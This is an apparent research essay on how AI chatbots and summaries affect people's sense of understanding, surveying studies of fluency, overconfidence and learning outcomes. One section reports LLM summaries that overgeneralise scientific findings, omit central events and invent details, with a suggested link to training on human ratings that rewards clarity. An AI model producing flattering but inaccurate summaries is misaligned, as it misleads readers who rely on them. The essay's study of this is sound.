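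Yet a chatbot also resembles another person, and people may be better at remembering what someone else told them. In *Mind or Machine?*, using a search engine raised people's cognitive self-esteem, but getting the same kind of help from a conversational digital agent did not. In a second experiment, a more humanlike agent may even have lowered it. The study seems to have been about voice assistants such as Siri, which differ considerably from a system that drafts three paragraphs for the user to paste into a report. Still, it is the best available reason to doubt that findings about Google apply to chatbots, where the effects could be weaker or reversed. Jones and Haga found, in a mock court hearing, that people who heard an expert claim to understand the science felt that they understood it too, partly because they felt similar to the expert. How similar people feel to a chatbot (or whether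 a scientist comes to treat one as a colleague) may therefore matter as much as how smoothly it answers.

Access to AI makes people less likely to admit that they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible shortcut. In the first of five experiments, participants declined 36 percent of the time without AI and 6 percent when they could consult it.

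In the experiment that measured confidence, with nothing at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. Later the researchers paid ten cents for each right answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and reminded people of this before every question. People with AI then declined to answer 8 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those without it. The pattern was much the same when the advice appeared on the screen without being requested.

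These results are limited evidence about whether people mistake a machine's knowledge for their own. Someone who confidently copies the AI's answer about the uniform may only be trusting the AI too much. To find out whether she had also mistaken its knowledge for her own, the researchers would have had to take the AI away and ask how well she expected to do on six new questions. An experiment by Li and colleagues, which *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises, comes closer to this test. People's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system had expressed, and it stayed high after the AI was gone.

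Kim, Yu and Yi (2026), in *The LLM Fallacy*, propose a name for the form this confusion might take with chatbots. A person commits the LLM fallacy when she treats work she produced with an LLM's help as evidence of what she can do alone. They give three conditions: the system must produce something that would normally take expertise, the exchange must be smooth enough that she stops noticing who contributed what, and the output must read like skilled human work. Whether the output is correct makes no difference, so someone who gets a flawless program from a chatbot and concludes that she can program has still committed the fallacy.

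The paper by Kim and colleagues is a conceptual proposal that describes patterns in coding, hiring and other work, and they state that these are not controlled tests. They cite evidence from other people's studies that programmers use generated solutions without taking in the reasoning, and that AI help can improve performance on a task without improving what people can do unaided. But the central claim is about people's opinion of their own ability, which none of those findings measures. A person can rely on a tool, learn nothing from it and know it. Experiments in which people overestimate their scores after AI help are more relevant, though a score earned with that help still doesn't measure what someone can do alone.

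One study that Kim and colleagues cite suggests the opposite, since it found that people who use AI to write may not feel that the text is theirs but still present themselves as its authors. Such people know where the text came from and are misleading others about it. An employer who reads their application will overrate their ability just as much as if they had fooled themselves too, which is one of the harms that Kim and colleagues worry about.

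### When "I understand" means "I can find out"

People who rate their understanding higher after a search, or after hearing that scientists understand something, may not be mistaken. In everyday life, "I understand how this works" may reasonably mean "I have access to an explanation". A doctor who says she understands a drug's interactions may be counting the reference book on her desk, and her patients are no worse off. The secrecy experiment fits this reading very well, because people's ratings rose only when they could in principle have obtained the scientists' explanation.

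The web studies fit this account less well. Fisher's searchers expected more activity in their own brains, and Ward's Google users expected to do better on a test without Google. A Judicature review of Sloman's book *The Knowledge Illusion* describes the bias as less a matter of overconfidence than of ignoring how much our actions depend on outside sources. This helps separate the cases, because the doctor knows she uses the reference book and would give a lower figure if asked how well she would do without it, while a person under the illusion would give nearly the same figure with or without the source.

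Even if someone who says she understands a subject means only that she has access to the answers, her claim stops being true when she loses that access. Fisher's examples are a power outage and a flight without Wi-Fi, and an exam or a meeting would do as well. The central-bank reader who counts the chatbot as part of her understanding is right that she understands interest rates only until a friend asks about thirty-year mortgages over dinner, when she can't consult it. Even when she has the chatbot with her, she has to think of the question, and knowing what to ask takes some understanding of her own.

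Having access to an explanation is also not enough to judge its source. Marcoccia's participants had access to a wrong answer about the uniform. Keil's neuroscientist can dismiss the astrologer because she knows enough about brains to see that the planets' positions are irrelevant. Someone who gets her whole account of monetary policy from one chatbot can't use that account to check whether it is any good. She can consult a central bank's website or an economist, but she will do so only if she remembers that the account isn't her own knowledge.

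Other people may also misread her. Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2016) found that people use the word "understands" to identify experts they should defer to. A colleague who hears her say that she understands monetary policy will bring her his questions without knowing that the answers come from a chatbot.

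## Why fluent text feels understood, and what AI summaries leave out

Eliseev found that people grow more confident when a search feels easy, which suggests a second possible cause of the illusion. People often take the ease of absorbing a text or idea, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign that they understand it. A reader may know that a chatbot wrote her summary and still overrate what she learned because the summary was easy to read.

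### How ease turns into confidence

People can't inspect their own understanding directly, so they judge it from cues. The central-bank reader knows all the words in her summary, each sentence follows from the one before, and she never has to go back. She takes this ease as a sign that she understands the subject, so she doesn't reread the summary or open a second source, and she never comes across the question about fixed-rate mortgages.

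Ease of reading is often a reasonable cue to understanding. An economist finds a page about interest rates easier to read than a beginner does because she knows more. But a page can also be easy because the subject is simple or the writer worked hard on it, and then its ease is a poor guide to what the reader could explain. If a chatbot makes every subject read equally smoothly, ease will no longer help readers tell the subjects they understand from those they don't, and their resolution should get worse.

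In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), the psychologist Shana Carpenter and colleagues varied how smoothly a lesson was delivered while keeping its content the same. Students watched a video of about a minute in which an instructor explained why nearly all calico cats are female. In one version, the instructor stood upright, made eye contact and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, the same instructor slumped, looked away and read haltingly from notes. Students who saw the smooth version predicted they would remember about half of the content, while those who saw the halting version predicted about a quarter. Both groups remembered roughly a quarter, so the students who saw the smooth version had overestimated how much they would remember.

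Later studies, some of them closer to a real lecture than a one-minute video is, found broadly similar but less consistent results. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found the result stated in their title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues used a 22-minute lecture in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors*. Students rated the fluent lecturer more highly but did not consistently score better on the test. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students’ Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* found a link between fluency and ratings in an actual course, but this correlation is weaker evidence of an illusion, since a fluent lecturer may also have prepared better explanations.

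The same paper reviews simpler experiments in which people expected to remember words better when the type was larger or easier to read, but did not in fact remember them better. Ease of reading may not fully explain this expectation. In *The Font-Size Effect on Judgments of Learning* (2014), Michael Mueller and colleagues found that people recognised large and small words equally quickly. People who had only heard about such an experiment also predicted that the large words would be more memorable. They seem to have relied on a belief about memory rather than on how easy the words felt to read. Some of Carpenter's students may likewise have assumed that people learn more from a confident lecturer.

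As Trout's historical examples suggest, a false explanation can feel as convincing as a true one. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, made two videos about force and designed them to be equally clear. One was correct. The other taught that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out, which fits the everyday experience that a bicycle stops when the rider stops pedalling. In fact, friction slows the bicycle, and the rider has to pedal only to counteract that friction. Among 149 learners, most of whom knew little physics, those who watched the false video had more misconceptions afterward than those who watched the correct one, but believed just as strongly that they had understood.

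The researchers had predicted that the false video would produce the stronger belief because it matches experience so well, but it did not. This fits the idea that the learners were responding to clarity, which was the same in both videos. It may also explain why popularity is a poor guide to quality. A German channel's video that introduced force with a similar misconception had nearly 600,000 views and 7,441 likes against 153 dislikes by June 2021.

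Students can even feel they learned more from the class that taught them less. In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared two kinds of class in an introductory physics course at Harvard. In one, students listened to a polished lecture. In the other, they worked on the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. Students switched formats for a second topic. They scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test after the group-work class than after the lecture, but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower.

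The researchers attribute this partly to the lecture's fluency and partly to students mistaking the effort of the active class for a sign of poor learning. The experiment can't isolate the effect of fluency, because the classes also differed in how much students talked, how often they got stuck and how familiar the format was. It does show that students who picked the class where they felt they were learning more would have picked the one where they learned less.

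Explanations can also satisfy people for reasons that have little to do with ease. In 2008, Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings and added irrelevant neuroscience to some of them. The neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to laypeople and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts. In *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (2016), Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that the effect extends to other sciences. People preferred explanations that included irrelevant details from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation.

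Robert Michael and colleagues (2013), in *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*, tried ten times, with nearly 2,000 people, to reproduce a finding that a picture of a brain makes a text more convincing. When they combined their data with the original results, the picture had little or no influence. There is better evidence that irrelevant technical sentences make an explanation more satisfying. Such sentences hardly make a text easier to read, so fluency cannot be the only thing that makes an explanation satisfying.

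### Whether people then stop checking

Fluency can keep people ignorant only if it changes what they do as well as how they feel, and the evidence that it changes behavior is much weaker. In a second experiment, Carpenter and her colleagues gave students a written script of the calico-cat lesson to study after the video. The time spent on the script did not differ significantly between students who had watched the smooth instructor and the other group, even though the first group should have felt they needed less study.

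Researchers have also tested the reverse idea, that difficulty makes people think harder. In a small experiment published in 2007 by Adam Alter and colleagues, students solved more trick questions when the font was hard to read. Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people, and found no benefit from the harder font. So at least this kind of difficulty does not reliably prompt people to check their reasoning.

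Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016) goes further and calls the idea that such contrived effects will harm real studying "unfounded and unlikely." The post recommends that researchers study more realistic differences in fluency, such as those between lecturers. The claim seems right about fonts, since a student preparing for an exam has better reasons to stop or continue than the size of the type. But someone who asks a chatbot a question out of curiosity has no exam, and may decide when to stop mainly by whether she feels she has understood.

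In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues, like Ylikoski, that people with limited time need a signal to stop inquiring, and he thinks a feeling of clarity often serves as one. He adds that someone who wants an audience to stop asking questions can exploit this signal by offering ideas designed to feel clear, much as a food company can add sugar to exploit a taste that once guided people towards nourishing food.

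Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic measures. A conspiracy theory lets a believer quickly explain almost any event and even critics' objections, so she feels the ease that usually comes with understanding. A university ranking reduces many incomparable qualities to one number, and applicants who find the number clear may never ask what went into it. In both cases, the feeling of clarity makes people less likely to examine the idea.

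Clear writing does usually help people understand. Bruce Britton and Sami Gülgöz (1991) revised a text about the air war in North Vietnam wherever a reader had to guess how one sentence was connected to the next. People who read the new version remembered more and better understood how the ideas were related. Readers of the introduction to natural selection in the study by Withall and colleagues also learned something from it. It would be unreasonable for a reader to distrust all clear writing, or for a writer to be obscure on purpose.

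Clear text helps some readers more than others. When Danielle McNamara and colleagues (1996) gave students more and less explicit versions of a text about heart disease, students who knew little about the subject learned more from the explicit version. Those who knew more did better on inference questions after reading the less explicit one, apparently because they had to work out the missing connections themselves.

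Nguyen can accept all this, because he objects to relying on the feeling of clarity, not to clear writing. A writer can make a text easier to read by spelling out how its ideas are connected, as Britton and Gülgöz did, or by removing complications. But removing complications also removes part of what there was to understand, so how suspicious readers should be of AI summaries depends a good deal on what the summaries leave out.

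### Summaries of scientific research

The most detailed evidence on this concerns the scope of scientific claims. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the 200 abstracts and 100 full articles they were based on. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a claim. It can drop the limits on who the claim is about, so "the patients in this trial" become "patients". It can change a result from past to present tense, so "the treatment reduced pain" becomes "the treatment reduces pain". It can also turn a result into advice.

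Most of the models broadened claims even when the researchers asked them to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. For some articles, the researchers also compared the AI summaries with summaries by human experts, and the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. News reports described this as "five times", which is easy to misread as a ratio of percentages. If 20 percent of the human summaries had contained a broad generalisation (an invented figure), 4.85 times the odds would mean about 55 percent of the AI summaries did, while 4.85 times the percentage would be 97 percent.

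Inside Higher Ed's *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (2025) reports that summaries were about twice as likely to contain generalised conclusions when the prompt told the model to stay faithful to the source and introduce no inaccuracies as when it asked only for the main findings. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but this is only a guess about the cause. Asking the model to preserve specific details, such as the population, the comparison and the duration, might work better than asking for accuracy in general.

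Another possible cause, which recalls Nguyen's argument, is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that people may give a lower rating to an answer that is very precise but complex. If so, training would favour summaries that feel clear, even if nobody intends to mislead readers, and a summary without qualifications often feels clearer.

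The study has limits. Changing the past tense to the present is a mild fault when the evidence is strong, and scientists do it in their own titles. The researchers also examined summaries rather than readers, so they did not measure whether anyone got a false idea of how far a result applies.

The models are also old. GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2023, ChatGPT-4o from May 2024 and Llama 3.3 from December 2024, and the newest came out in early 2025. Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so it is unsafe to assume that the problem has since been fixed. The trend was not universal, since the researchers found Anthropic's Claude models the most faithful and recommended them. The percentages are best read as results for those ten models, and you would have to test a model released in 2026 to know how it behaves.

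In other comparisons, AI summaries have come much closer to human ones. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), experts scored summaries of medical research by ten experienced specialists and three LLMs (versions of Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1). The specialists' summaries did slightly better overall, though not on every measure, and Sonnet's were comparable to them. Evaluators asked to pick out the human summary were right in 32 of 50 attempts. One evaluator recognised the specialist's summary by its effort to interpret the data as a clinician would. Another found GPT-4o's more useful because it included dosing ranges. These models are no longer recent either, but the result is evidence that not every LLM summary is a crude simplification.

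### A finding without its qualifications

Inside Higher Ed describes a summary that called a diabetes drug an "effective and safe treatment" when the original finding was that it had done better than a placebo. An invented example shows what readers can lose when a summary changes a finding in this way.

The finding is that, in adults with type 2 diabetes who were already taking metformin (a standard diabetes medicine), the drug lowered average blood sugar more than a placebo did over 24 weeks. It has three qualifications: the patients, the comparison and the length of the trial. The summary is that the drug is an effective and safe treatment for type 2 diabetes. Suppose two people with no medical training consider three what-if questions, one after reading the finding and the other after reading the summary.

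| What if... | Reader of the finding | Reader of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| the patient takes no metformin? | The trial did not include such patients, so the drug might work differently. | The drug should work. |
| the doctor could prescribe an established drug instead? | The drug beat a placebo, which gives no reason to prefer it to another drug. | The drug is effective, so it seems a good choice. |
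| the patient takes it for ten years? | The evidence stops at 24 weeks, so the benefit may fade or harms may appear. | The drug is safe, so she can keep taking it. |

The reader of the full finding knows that these cases are open questions and why, while the reader of the summary has an answer to each that the evidence does not support. The qualifications connect the result to its conditions, so removing them removes much of what there was to understand.

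Including the qualifications makes the finding only 13 words longer. A specialist might supply them herself, because she knows that drug trials are often short and often use a placebo. However, *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites a study by Etkin and colleagues in which people who were already good at comprehension understood AI summaries less accurately than the original texts, perhaps because the summaries lacked critical details.

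### Missing events and false details

A summary can also omit the main event. In September 2026, Mattea Sim and Tadayoshi Kohno of Georgetown University and Yael Eiger of the University of Washington published *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. They made two 25-second animated videos in Grand Theft Auto V. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again. The only planned difference was that one video had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT and Gemini each summarised both videos five times. According to Volný's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, the researchers asked for everything important in at least 300 words.

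On average, the summaries omitted 51.6 percent of the 19 details the researchers had listed as central. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. All 20 contained errors, between seven and 21 each according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*, and some said there was no pedestrian. All of Gemini's summaries and 30 percent of ChatGPT's contained serious inaccuracies, though ChatGPT more often invented things, such as other vehicles.

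These figures describe how two systems handled short animated clips, and they should not be applied to summaries of text. A model that leaves the collision out of a 300-word description has probably failed to detect it, whereas a model that drops a qualification when summarizing an abstract had that qualification in its input. In both cases, though, the fluent text looks complete to a reader who doesn't know the source. Only someone who has seen the video can tell that 300 words about a red car at a junction leave out the collision.

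The second part of the study tested memory. A day or two after watching a video, 328 people read a ChatGPT summary of it, one sentence at a time. Half read a summary that named the correct sign, and the others read one in which the researchers had deliberately changed the sign. Everyone then had to name the sign from their memory of the video. Of those who read the correct summary, 83.6 percent were right, compared with 44.8 percent of those who read the misleading one.

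Telling people that an AI wrote the text did not reliably improve their accuracy. Among those who read the misleading version, 46.3 percent were right if they believed an AI had written it, and 43.4 percent if they believed a human transcriber had. Techno-Science notes that psychologists have known for decades that information people receive after an event can alter their memory of it. The study follows a 1978 experiment that used human-written text, so the result is not evidence that AI text is especially misleading.

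It also doesn't show that people's memories were overwritten. In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected that in the older experiments, someone who had forgotten the sign might accept the one in the text. Someone who did this would be wrong after a misleading summary and right after a correct one, which would widen the difference even though her memory hadn't changed. In either case, the test measured memory rather than understanding.

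Other experiments differ on how much a misleading summary matters. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave 180 people an article to read, then exposed some of them to false details in a summary or a chatbot conversation. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than no summary, but the difference was not reliable. The misleading chatbot had the largest effect. The longer delay in the road-sign study may explain part of the contrast, since people are easier to mislead about an event as their memory of it fades. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) also left a day's gap in a study with 432 people, and found that errors in an AI-generated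 police report distorted people's memory and perception of an incident.

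## Experiments on people who learn a subject from AI

The road-sign experiment tested whether an AI summary can distort what people already remember, but people more often ask AI about things they don't yet know. Since about 2024, researchers have tested how much people learn this way and, less often, how much they think they have learned. In some experiments, people who used AI learned less than people who studied without it, but didn't notice. In others, they learned less and knew it, or they learned more.

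### What a decisive experiment needs

To test whether a chatbot gives people an illusion of understanding interest rates, researchers have to assign people at random to the chatbot or to another source, such as a textbook page. People who choose chatbots may already be more confident or know less. Both groups also need the same information. If the chatbot mentions fixed-rate mortgages and the textbook page doesn't, the chatbot group may do better on a test only because of that difference.

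After studying, each person predicts how many of ten what-if questions she can answer without help. She then answers them without the chatbot or the textbook. Because she predicts a score instead of rating her understanding from 1 to 7, the researchers can compare the two groups' overestimates as well as their scores.

Giving everyone the same information makes the experiment less realistic, because a chatbot's answer and a page of search results usually contain different facts. An experiment that lets the facts vary can show which source teaches people more. But if the chatbot users learn less, researchers can't tell whether the cause was the information itself or getting it from a chatbot.

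### The same text from a chatbot and on a page

One small experiment comes close to meeting all these conditions. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work. ChatGPT-4.5 had written a detailed explanation for each question in advance. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT that returned these prepared texts. Another group read the same texts on a screen without knowing their source, and a control group got no texts.

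The students rated from 1 to 7 how good an explanation they could give, then wrote the explanation and rated it. The chatbot users' ratings fell the most, by 0.54 points more than the direct readers' and 0.90 points more than the control group's. The direct readers' ratings therefore fell 0.36 points more than the control group's, so reading a good explanation may inflate confidence a little whatever its source. That 0.36-point difference could be due to chance.

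Whether a larger drop means a larger illusion depends partly on the quality of the explanations. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the chatbot users wrote less accurate explanations than the direct readers. The researchers assessed the explanations using human coders and cruder measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning. Unless the chatbot users also started with lower ratings, they overrated themselves more than the direct readers did. The ratings and the accuracy scores are on different scales, so the experiment can't show how large either group's overestimate was.

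Both groups read the same words, so the fluency of the text cannot explain the difference between them. Asking a question and receiving an answer may make people feel they have done some of the work, or they may skim a chatbot's answer more than they would an ordinary page. The chatbot users also knew they were dealing with an AI, whereas the direct readers did not know who had written their text. Another group, given the same text with a label naming ChatGPT, would have helped separate these possibilities.

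The difference between the chatbot users and the direct readers was only narrowly statistically significant (p = .030), with about 34 students in each group, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared chatbot designs and found a similar result. People who used the standard chatbot had high perceived understanding but the least measured learning.

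### Logic problems solved with ChatGPT

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), the best-known paper on overconfidence with AI, tested how well people can judge a score they earned with AI's help, rather than their understanding of a subject they learned from it. In its first study, 246 people in the United States worked through 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT-4o open beside them, and had to send it at least one prompt for every problem.

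Participants who used AI got an average of 12.98 out of 20 problems right, about three more than an earlier sample who worked on the same problems without AI. They thought they had got 16.50 right on average, an overestimate of about three and a half problems, or 18 percentage points.

The earlier comparison was weak because the two groups took part at different times. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes a second study that corrected this. Some of its 452 participants used AI and others worked alone, and the researchers promised a bonus to anyone who correctly estimated their own score. The AI users again scored higher than the others and overestimated their scores. They were also highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, so their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

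The first study gives a reason to doubt that fluent explanations caused most of the overestimate. Before seeing the problems, participants predicted that they would get 15.96 right with AI. After forty minutes of working with ChatGPT, their estimate was only half a point higher. They also guessed that ChatGPT would get 16.54 right on its own, almost exactly the score they later gave themselves. They seem to have formed an opinion of the AI and then used that opinion to estimate their own results.

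If so, the study is mainly evidence of overtrust. A more accurate model would have shrunk the overestimate without improving anyone's understanding of the logic. For example, if ChatGPT had solved 17 of the problems and people had copied its answers, their estimate of 16.5 would have been nearly perfect. Neither study tested people on new problems without the AI, so neither measured understanding.

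The researchers also report that AI removed the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of low scorers to overestimate themselves more than high scorers do. Dolan writes that low and high scorers overestimated their scores by similar amounts. In the first study, however, the lowest-scoring 110 people overestimated by an average of 4.5 problems and the top 22 by only 1.7. Sorting people by their scores produces some of this difference, because unlucky guessers end up in the bottom group. The researchers based their claim on a statistical model, so it depends on that model's assumptions.

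Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

### Practising with AI and then losing it

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), Turkish high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4, with a version of it set up to give hints and withhold answers, or with no AI. They then all took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than the students without AI, but scored 17 percent worse on the test. These figures are relative, so if the students without AI had averaged 50 marks out of 100 on the test (an invented number), those with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 41.

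The students with the hint-giving version solved 127 percent more practice problems, and the hints largely prevented the later harm. Both AI groups had practised with GPT-4, so the harm came from how the students could use it rather than from simply having access to it.

In its review of earlier research, *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students with unrestricted access did not recognise their decline. This comes closer to an illusion of understanding than anything in the logic study. If these students felt they had learned as much as their classmates but scored lower, they overestimated themselves more than their classmates did. Their mistake is understandable, because they had just got many practice problems right. However, the groups did not see the same information, and solving a mathematics problem is only one way to show understanding.

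More recent experiments have found similar losses. In one part of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 201 people worked on five reading comprehension problems from the SAT, an American college admission test. The researchers gave a randomly chosen 104 of them access to GPT-5 in a sidebar and gave the other 97 a sidebar of general test-taking tips. Everyone then answered three more problems without the AI, and the people who had used GPT-5 did worse. Both groups had a sidebar during practice, so the results do not simply reflect a change of screen for one group.

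Five problems, though, are almost certainly too few to have damaged anyone's ability to read. People who had just been getting answers without effort may have been less willing to struggle with the next passage, as the word "persistence" in the paper's title suggests. That would be a real harm from using AI, but a person can give up early on a passage without overrating how well she understood it.

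Most of these tests came straight after practice, but *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* (Barcaui) tested students after 45 days. The study randomly assigned 120 undergraduates who were learning about AI to study with ChatGPT or with traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test. The students who had used ChatGPT remembered less. The delay makes this a better measure of lasting knowledge than a test on the same afternoon, but the result again doesn't show how much the students thought they had learned.

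### Learning less and knowing it

People who learn from AI can also end up knowing less and rating their knowledge correspondingly lower. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments in which 10,462 participants researched a topic with either an LLM or an ordinary web search. In the first, described in PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, 1,104 people researched how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

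The LLM users reported learning less than the web searchers did. Their advice was also shorter, more generic and less factual (Melumad, 2025, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*). In one experiment, 1,501 people judged the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the LLM users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET, 2025, *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search*).

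The difference persisted when the researchers gave both groups the same facts, so it did not arise merely because the chatbot had told the LLM users less. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad reports that people who got live web links along with the LLM's answer still did not explore the subject in any more depth.

Melumad and Yun propose that finding and combining sources deepens people's knowledge, and that a ready-made synthesis spares them this work. Their explanation does not involve an illusion of understanding. The LLM users rated their own learning lower than the web searchers rated theirs, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fluent answers always made people feel that they had learned more. The researchers compared the groups' ratings with each other rather than with a test score, so the LLM users may still have overestimated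 what they knew.

Participants in Melumad and Yun's study judged how much they had learned after writing their advice, according to Science News Explores. Trying to advise a friend about a vegetable garden may expose gaps in knowledge, much as trying to explain a zipper does. Aslanov and Felmer's chatbot users also rated themselves lower after writing. Melumad and Yun's LLM users may have felt well informed when they closed the chatbot, and realised otherwise only when they had to write. A rating taken before the writing would have shown whether they did.

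The advice may also be an unreliable measure of what participants learned. PsyPost notes that they were paid regardless of the quality of their advice. People who found the research easy may also have put less effort into writing, in which case a short piece of advice would understate what they knew.

Maier and colleagues found no sign of AI-induced overconfidence in their own August 2026 experiment. They had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic, either without AI or with an LLM assistant under one of four conditions. The assistant gave guidance on how to approach a problem, and the complete answer only if asked. Everyone then took a test without AI. All the groups underestimated their scores, by amounts that did not differ reliably between groups.

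One reason may be that fraction arithmetic is a procedure. Rozenblit and Keil found no illusion for procedures, perhaps because people notice when they get stuck. But the Turkish students were also doing mathematics, and they did not notice their own decline. Their chatbot gave answers freely, which may have kept them from getting stuck.

### When people learn more from AI

The strongest evidence that AI summaries can teach people more comes from an experiment on learning history. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 193 people read about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Half the texts came from GPT-4o and half from a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. People who read the AI summary scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on factual questions.

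A second experiment repeated the comparison with about 1,900 people who resembled the American population in age, education, income and several other respects. The human text was now a Wikipedia article, edited to the same length as the AI summary. The researchers added a second topic, a student campaign in the late 1960s that led many American universities to create ethnic studies departments. The advantage for the AI summaries was again 0.48 standard deviations.

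Telling people that an AI had written the text made no reliable difference to how much they learned. People also learned no less when the researchers had prompted GPT-4o to write from a conservative or liberal point of view, and readers of these slanted summaries still outscored readers of Wikipedia. The AI summaries helped people at every level of education and digital literacy.

In the first experiment, ChatGPT had an unfair advantage because the researchers gave it the test questions and answers before it wrote the summary. They did this to make sure that both texts contained the relevant facts, but it may have led the model to emphasize those facts more. The second experiment largely avoided this problem by using questions that readers could answer from any of the texts.

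Karell and colleagues think the AI texts may have worked better than Wikipedia's because they were easier to read, with shorter sentences. Carpenter's students remembered no more from a fluent lecturer than from a halting one. The results may differ because the AI summaries were better written, while the fluent lecturer only had better delivery. If the people who read the AI texts felt that they had learned more than the Wikipedia readers, they would have been right, because they had learned more facts.

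The study does not show whether readers understood the strike better, because its questions tested recall immediately after reading. Someone can remember how many workers walked out without being able to say what would have happened if the other unions had stayed at work. The researchers also did not ask readers how well they thought they understood the events, so the study did not measure the illusion of understanding. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* cites work by Çelik and colleagues in which texts simplified by ChatGPT helped students understand what they read and draw inferences from it. Etkin's skilled readers, however, understood originals better than AI summaries, so the benefit probably depends on how hard the reader finds the original.

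In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help from ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help gained 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those without help. They also gained more than those with the tutors' help, but that difference was too small to be reliable. ChatGPT's help consisted of worked solutions, so people can still learn in some cases when they are shown a complete answer.

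*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which people practised mathematics with an LLM tutor, with LLM "peers", with both or with neither. On a test without assistance, people who had practised alone got about 42 percent right, those with only peers about 48 percent, those with only the tutor about 59 percent, and those with both about 65 percent. These percentages are rough because each person answered only two test questions and the researchers had to use a simpler analysis when their planned one failed.

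People who had only the peers rated the test as less difficult than did people who had the tutor or practised alone, though they did little better than those who practised alone. The tutor's students learned considerably more but didn't find the test noticeably easier than the control group did. Rating a test's difficulty is different from predicting one's score, but if good AI teaching mainly produced a feeling of ease, we would expect the tutor's students to have found the test easier.

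Reviews that combine many trials also find benefits on average. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 randomised studies of LLM learning aids, with 955 students, and finds a gain of 0.53 standard deviations on tests of theoretical knowledge. The results vary so much that the reviewers expect a new study to find anything from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88 standard deviations, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. *The calculator analogy* summarises four other reviews from 2025, which found moderate to large gains in achievement. However, Maier and colleagues cite a review of programming research in which AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on what they learned.

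These averages don't measure whether the students knew how much they had learned, and they come largely from studies of old models. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no reliable difference in learning between model versions, even though ChatGPT-4 reasons better than ChatGPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that the tasks may have been too easy for the improvement to matter. The finding may not hold for models released years later.

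### The studies compared

In the table below, a dash means that the study's main results do not include that measure.

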